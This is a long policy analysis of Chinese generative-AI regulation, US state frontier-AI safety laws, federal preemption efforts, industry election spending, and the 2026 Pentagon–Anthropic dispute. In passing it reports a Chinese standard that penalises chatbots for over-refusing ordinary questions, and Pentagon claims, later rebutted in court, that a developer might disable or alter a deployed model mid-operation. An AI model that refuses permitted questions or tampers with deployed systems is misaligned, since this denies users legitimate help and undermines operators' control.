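A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes "unprecedented pushback" against the draft from scholars, researchers and companies. The scholars' objections are easier to trace because they published them, and China Policy's survey of the debate, *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*, quotes many of them by name. Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, called it impractical to expect developers to verify the accuracy of their training data. Wang Ran of Tianjin University objected to the ban on profiling users, since nearly all online services do it. Zan Lingxiao, a prosecutor, thought the law should punish people who use AI to spread falsehoods. Zan also objected to the real-name requirement because people can use a search engine without showing identification.

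The request that the final text follows most closely concerns the security assessment. According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars proposed requiring one only for services that could actually sway public opinion or mobilise people, and the final version does almost exactly that. This is good evidence that scholars influenced the rules, but not that AI developers did. The change may have exempted few companies, since a chatbot open to everyone can easily be said to affect public opinion.

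Companies were less open than scholars, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that large technology firms "quietly lobbied" for similar changes. It singles out Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared. Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi and four facial-recognition companies, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes attached to ministries. They say several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts. Neither account reproduces what a company asked for, so it isn't possible to attribute a particular clause to Baidu or anyone else.

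The best evidence that developers influenced the rules concerns accuracy. Industry representatives questioned whether anyone could guarantee the truth of data from the open internet, and the CAC dropped the guarantee. But Zhang Ping and other scholars made the same point, and they might have persuaded the CAC on their own. According to The China Project, consultation with industry "likely" explains why the CAC dropped the three-month deadline, which is plausible given what meeting it would have cost. Companies gained commercially when the CAC removed the profiling ban, though the documented complaint came from Wang. Duan and colleagues attribute the exemption for internal use to public comments in general. Nobody in these accounts seems to have asked the CAC to drop the small fines.

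Officials responsible for economic growth also had a say. The NDRC, the economic planning agency, signed the final text directly after the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment treats this as a sign of the NDRC's rising power, because Chinese officials judge a ministry's influence partly by its place in the order of signatures.

I would put less weight on the order than that.

The order of the signatures probably reflects official protocol rather than influence over AI policy. The education ministry signed third, but it is hardly the third most influential body on AI. The education, science, industry and police ministries appear in the same order in a 2021 policy document that Sheehan lists.

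The increase from one agency to seven is also weak evidence, because the CAC had issued its two earlier drafts alone too and brought in other agencies at the end, partly to win their support. The signatures of the NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology are stronger evidence, since neither had signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis.

Officials also had economic reasons to soften the rules. China's growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips. ChatGPT had also shown that Chinese developers were behind. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Beijing tightens control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels vulnerable. On this view, officials might have softened the rules without any lobbying. These pressures explain why officials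 were willing to listen in 2023, but the objections from experts and companies better explain which clauses they rewrote.

The CAC approved its version of the rules internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after the comment period closed. Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies and promised them support on 12 July, the day before the final text appeared. His meeting publicized the friendlier policy but can't have shaped the CAC's version.

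The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) proposed the rules, and the party leadership could have stopped them. Other ministries could probably have delayed them by withholding their signatures. Companies could not stop or delay them, even by going to court.

There are no reports that anyone suffered for criticising the draft. Scholars attacked it under their own names, and some people wanted stricter rules. Fang Binxing, who helped build China's internet censorship system, warned that chatbots could manipulate their users and so threaten the state. Sheehan thinks the debate was unusually open because the subject was new and technical. But none of the critics China Policy quotes disputed the party's right to control political content. Companies had a particular reason to be discreet, because in 2020 Xi had cancelled Ant Group's stock market listing after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised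 the government.

### How a company registers a chatbot

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but do not explain how to pass one. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published detailed requirements in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published them in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A revised version became a national standard in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction says it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its chatbot registered.

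According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the 2025 standard, a company must start by taking a random sample from each source of training data before collecting anything. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. After collecting the data, it must check again, then filter what remains. It must also have records of where the data came from and consent for personal information.

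The company then tests the model against 31 types of risk, including political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all of them. The threshold applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't pass by adding a filter to an unsafe model. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy, the test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and the list of forbidden keywords at least 10,000 entries.

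The standard also guards against chatbots that are safe but useless because they refuse every sensitive question. The 2024 version called for two further sets of at least 500 questions each. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 percent of those in the other, which included ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture. A company therefore has to teach its model an acceptable answer about the Communist Party, because refusals would count against it. Under the 2025 text, a model must refuse "obviously extreme" questions and attempts to draw out illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered".

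The standard sets no comparable number for factual accuracy. It requires only that companies use technical measures to reduce errors. The concession companies and scholars won in July 2023 has therefore survived, while the political requirements have become more exact.

After testing, the company submits its assessment to the CAC and files details of its algorithms and training data in the registry, which publishes a shortened version. CAC teams also test the models by asking them questions, with a strong focus on politically sensitive subjects. Sheehan reports that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app under the earlier rules, and that CAC officials at the first meetings "displayed little understanding of the technical details".

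This lack of expertise helps to explain why AI developers helped to write the standard. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities, a police research institute and the national cybersecurity response centre. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who had welcomed the softer rules in 2023, was one of the individual drafters. In the United States, letting developers help to write a test that they have to pass would raise suspicions of regulatory capture. But according to CSET, the final standard is more demanding on copyright and personal data than an earlier draft. CSET also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

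Enforcement began before the Interim Measures took effect. According to the lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services in China on 31 July 2023 and told their developers that they lacked the necessary permits. The store cited the deep synthesis rules. By 4 September eleven companies had completed their filings and, in the words of a report that Sun and Zeng quote, "received approval" to serve the public. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 services registered in 2023 and another 238 in 2024, for a total of 302.

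China's "filing" process works much like licensing, though the word normally means notifying the authorities. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The New York Times, in *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, that OpenAI and Alibaba face "quite different" legal requirements for testing before release. Altman had wanted licensing to catch dangerous abilities, whereas the Chinese process focuses on information and personal data.

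### Rules since 2023

The CAC has kept adding rules for particular uses of AI. In March 2025 Chinese regulators adopted labelling measures that took effect that September. Companies must put a visible notice on AI-generated content and embed a hidden label in the file's metadata. The measures extended a duty from the deep synthesis rules. The Carnegie Endowment presents them as part of a return to tighter control after DeepSeek's success early that year, and its account mentions no lobbying by companies or scholars on either side.

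Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 added provisions on AI and allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The Interim Measures refer violators to this law, so companies that were spared a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan in 2023 may now face a maximum 100 times larger. The authorities are unlikely to impose the maximum for a chatbot's bad answer, but the concession on fines now looks even less valuable.

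On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, another commentary from Han Kun, Jia and Long (2026) write that media reports of extreme incidents had increased the pressure for regulation. They suggest that the CAC may need to define "emotional interaction" more clearly. The April 2023 draft had already told companies to prevent all users from becoming addicted to generated content or relying on it too much. A prosecutor, Zhu Geda, asked the CAC to delete that clause or limit it to recreational AI, and the final version of the clause protected only minors.

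Scholars have had much less success with a general AI law. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft for the National People's Congress. That August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model text, which DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* examines. The China Project expected an official draft in late 2024. By then, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the government had put the law off and chosen to change existing rules gradually instead, as part of its push for growth. Jia and Long confirm that China still had no dedicated AI law at the start of 2026.

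The delay came despite academic support for a law. The introduction to *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of short papers by legal scholars, described faster legislation as the mainstream view in the field, although scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules. Those disagreements may have made it easier to wait. Scholars had helped to rewrite a rule in 2023 that the CAC already wanted to issue, but they could not make the leadership pass a law that it had decided to postpone.

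## American state laws on frontier AI and the fight to override them

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding safety laws for frontier AI developers, but Congress has not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, much stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each endorsed at least one of the milder laws that followed. Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws, but they have not managed to pass the federal statute this requires.

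### SB 1047, the bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and keep the ability to shut down any copy of a model under their control, a requirement known as the "kill switch". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities.

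In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, experts say that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress, where Altman had proposed licensing a year earlier. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to do the same. Some staff researchers thus publicly contradicted their employers.

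In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, objecting to a new state agency for frontier models and to letting the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. In August, lawmakers removed the agency and narrowed the grounds for such lawsuits. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. These amendments are better evidence of a company's influence than anything known about China's 2023 rules, because Anthropic's request is public and the amendments follow it closely.

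In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This seems unlikely to have been his main reason, because the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models, and its heaviest duties fall only on companies with high revenue. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he was also concerned that stringent rules could burden California's leading AI companies in a global race. The companies had been telling him much the same thing, though a governor of California would know how much the industry matters to the state without being lobbied.

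### SB 53, the bill that passed

Newsom asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Their report of June 2025 favoured transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. They may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks.

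The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first serious violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would have been at least $10 million.

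The new law requires neither a kill switch nor an audit. Lawmakers added an audit requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. Instead, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Lawmakers also dropped a clause that would have let the attorney general recommend extending the law to smaller developers, even though that clause would have answered the objection in Newsom's veto message.

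Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. The bill's final text includes a much narrower version of this idea, which lets the state accept incident reports filed under equivalent federal rules.

Anthropic had also published a proposal for a transparency law that July, while legislators were working on SB 53, and the bill resembles that proposal. But the experts' report had recommended similar measures, and the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks. CSIS describes the result as "coevolution" between governments and companies, which seems right. CSIS also notes that Anthropic's proposal left out security measures such as protecting a model's weights, while SB 53 and the other state bills require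 them.

It is unclear which models the law covers. As of May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, listed only three that had used more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, since companies often keep the number of operations secret. A regulator will have the same difficulty unless developers volunteer the information.

### New York and Illinois

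New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly, wrote it with Senator Andrew Gounardes. In New York a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, so lobbyists who lose the vote can still press for changes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after months of negotiation, and the amendments followed in 2026.

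The final law is considerably weaker than the bill that passed. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final version also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, along with any mention of distilled models, which are small models that learn from the output of larger ones. CSIS thinks legislators had included distilled models because of DeepSeek's success with a cheap model in January 2025.

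New York, like California, had also planned to require outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the provision was "quietly stripped after months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence". CSIS agrees that the industry fought it fiercely. Neither account identifies the companies responsible. New York also dropped the planned protections for whistleblowers, although they would have placed very little burden on the companies.

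Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins says that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will need an independent audit every year from January 2028. The state's technology lobby opposed the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, two years after opposing California's SB 1047.

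OpenAI may have changed its position partly because the audit is less demanding than it seems. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published framework, so a company with a vague or undemanding framework could pass easily. The auditor would still catch a company that promised tests and then skipped them to meet a release date.

The four texts differ most on audits and fines. CSIS gives Illinois's reporting deadline as 15 days, while da Costa, in *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, gives it as 72 hours. CSIS is the more reliable source because it compared the bills provision by provision.

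| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue for frontier developers |
| Kill switch | Yes | No | No | No |
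| Outside audit | Every year | No; disclose any outside evaluation | No; disclose any outside evaluation | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
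| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Critics of state regulation often say that it creates a patchwork of conflicting rules. Lawyers who advise the companies disagree about whether this has happened with frontier AI. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 315 adds to an "emerging patchwork", whereas *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes three states using the same regulatory template. The table supports the second view, since a company that meets the shortest deadline and commissions the Illinois audit will have done most of what all three states require. The patchwork criticism is stronger when applied to the hundreds of other state AI bills, on subjects from hiring to deepfakes.

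### The attempts at preemption

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of forty state attorneys general objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

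The AI companies had also disagreed on this. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House in March 2025 for federal rules that would override state laws. Amodei opposed the moratorium in a newspaper article that June, calling ten years far too long for a technology changing so fast.

Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in December 2025, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports. Trump signed an executive order the same month. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. SB 53 still took effect on schedule three weeks later, and New York and Illinois went ahead with their own laws.

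The administration set out its legal theory in recommendations for a statute that it sent to Congress in March 2026. Biometric Update reports that the White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their control over where companies build data centres, and their say in how their own agencies use AI. This division is reasonable if Congress writes adequate rules for development, but without them nobody would regulate the models.

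In June 2026, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, tried to supply such rules in a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers and override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The laws it would override go beyond those on catastrophic risks. They include a California law that requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated images and sound, according to a Q&A from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The draft would replace the duty to mark content with voluntary standards.

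The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but advised Congress not to pass it as written. It wanted Congress to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies stronger powers. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill includes independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards, with heavier duties for larger developers. California and New York had dropped independent audits from their own bills.

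Congress did not pass either proposal before the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won control of both chambers. Any bill the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished will expire in early January 2027. A Democratic majority is unlikely to pass the kind of moratorium House Republicans wanted, but it could still accept limited preemption in exchange for stronger federal rules. Amodei is among those now asking for a federal law. Any such bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

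### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

When the companies asked for preemption in March 2025, they relied heavily on the argument that the United States is competing with China. OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state rules could weaken both the economy and national security. Google wrote that government decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these statements and shows that the argument predates today's chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

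Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that this case for deregulation holds only if three assumptions are all true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than the added risks take away.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting American lead is the strongest part of the article. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Chinese developers could catch up partly because the price of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens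 (words or parts of words) in about two years. Researchers also published much of what they learned and took the rest with them when they changed jobs.

Some of these figures exaggerate the change. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the American lead fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but the best models were then scoring around 90 percent, which left the leader little room to pull ahead. Newer and harder tests can show a wider gap. Abiri's comparison also ends in early 2025.

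On the second assumption, Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can help companies innovate, as environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. BYD is Chinese, so the comparison is not very reassuring for an American company worried about falling behind. On the third, Abiri argues that a reckless race would spread tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and might end with systems that nobody can control.

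The best reply starts from the premise that leads are short. If the United States is only a few months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by a few months could erase its whole lead. A short lead could also matter a great deal if AI systems help to build their successors, because the leader would then improve faster than its rivals. Abiri partly concedes this, writing that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits.

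This is a serious argument against a long compulsory delay, and it might have applied to parts of SB 1047. It is much weaker against SB 53, which mostly makes developers publish plans and report accidents. That work takes staff time but need not delay a release. Chinese developers have to pass the CAC's security assessment before they open a chatbot to the public, and none of the three American states requires anything similar. Anthropic's conduct also suggests that a developer can support both American leadership in AI and state regulation. It told the White House in March 2025 that it supported efforts to strengthen American "dominance" in AI, and endorsed SB 53 six months later.

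### The money

OpenAI's reported spending on lobbying in Washington rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though it also lobbies on many issues other than AI.

Spending on elections soon far exceeded what the two AI companies spent on lobbying. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz backed a new network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million to support candidates of both parties who favoured the industry and to oppose those who would hold it back. The network also cited competition with China in its statement of aims.

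The official filings show a smaller sum and very few donors. By 31 March 2026 the main super PAC had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. About 99 percent of it came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. OpenAI does not appear among the main donors, but Brockman was financing opponents of state regulation the same year his company endorsed the Illinois law.

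The network told NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the super PACs' filings to the end of that year. The larger total also covers affiliates, including Build American AI, a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check that figure.

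Anthropic funded the opposing side, giving $20 million of company money in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and works with super PACs for each party. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who was running for Congress in New York City. They spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. His defeat was the industry network's most visible success, though it's impossible to say how many votes the advertising changed. In an interview that Bot Mutiny quotes, Bores took some comfort in the attention the money had brought to AI.

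After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in hand. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) connects the change to a backlash among voters of both parties. Sledge also found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says broke the disclosure rules.

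Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in the general election. Public First, a rival and therefore not a neutral source, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races.

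White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with results by 4 November and found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine. But crypto groups spent about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, including the money behind the most expensive defeat, in Ohio's Senate race. Republicans also had a bad year, so many of these candidates might have lost whatever the AI companies did. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, adds that the groups won every race in which their candidate was already the clear favourite. Those wins may earn goodwill in Congress, but they are poor evidence that the money decides elections.

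### Who could stop the laws, and what dissent cost

State legislators proposed the four bills, and advocacy groups helped write some of them. Governors could veto the bills, and Newsom vetoed one. Congress could still override the laws, and a court could strike them down. The companies could not block the bills themselves, but they secured substantial changes. Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 are the clearest example. The lower fines in New York and the lack of audit requirements in two states also suited the industry, though the public record rarely links a specific change to a specific company.

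These changes raise a suspicion of regulatory capture, specifically that large companies accepted rules close to their existing practice to avoid stricter ones. This differs from the usual form of capture, in which rules burden smaller competitors, because the revenue threshold spares those competitors and puts most of the costs on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. CSIS provides some support for the suspicion, finding that the most demanding state bills failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Illinois is a partial exception, because annual outside audits were not yet standard practice when legislators voted for them.

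No state punished a company for opposing these bills. The pressure on dissenters came mostly from private companies and their backers, and it fell mainly on supporters of regulation. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small non-profit that supported the bill, and its lawyer Nathan Calvin, demanding material including their private communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was funding its critics. Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation.

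In October 2025 David Sacks of the White House accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state legislation. Anthropic kept lobbying for state laws and, four months later, made its donation to Public First Action. Bores suffered more for his position, because the industry's money helped end his campaign for Congress, but he kept his state assembly seat while he ran. His law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

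## The US government's power over AI developers: Anthropic in 2026

American AI developers can criticise the government and sue it, but it still has a great deal of power over them. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors because the company would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions. A federal judge ruled most of the penalties illegal, but an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts. In June a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, and the restriction lasted 18 days.

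### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side disputed. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

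In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed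 picture of anyone's life.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the rules. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, Parnell wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

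If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the two limits would have barely constrained it. But the two sides also disagreed about what the law allows. Parnell treated mass surveillance as already illegal, while the example that worried Amodei was a legal purchase of data, which a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out.

The Pentagon's strongest argument was that the military would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to either limit. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him this in December. No commander would want to depend on such a call, so the Pentagon had a good reason to buy from another company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

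### The deadline and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

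At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

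The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* compared the ban on contractors to the restrictions Congress placed on the Chinese company Huawei. It noted that no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced an equivalent sanction. Several federal agencies had banned DeepSeek, but the Pentagon had not declared it a supply-chain risk.

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the announcements. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might get worse as the company fed it new data. He also accused Anthropic of being "increasingly hostile" in the press and of questioning how the military had used Claude during an operation.

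The government's technical claims did not hold up in the lawsuit. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon tests any replacement before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings. The complaint about the operation came from an Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

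The government did not behave as though it feared sabotage either. On 4 March, two days after the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". The deal showed how little leverage one developer has when a competitor is ready to replace it. Hegseth had already told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

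Many people at rival companies supported Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the penalties would discourage experts from discussing the technology's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in a second court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and four technology trade associations also filed briefs there.

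The associations let companies oppose the ban without confronting the Pentagon under their own names. Some members had built Claude into products they sold to the government and now had to rework those products. They also feared that the government could impose a similar ban on their own companies without warning.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first, passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, before Lin in California. Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

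Lin suspended the bans and the first designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. To win on free speech, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government did not dispute that the penalties would have this deterrent effect. Lin relied heavily on what the officials had written, including Michael's complaint about the press, to assess their motive. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused the government's terms quietly, and Lin found that it had not proved this.

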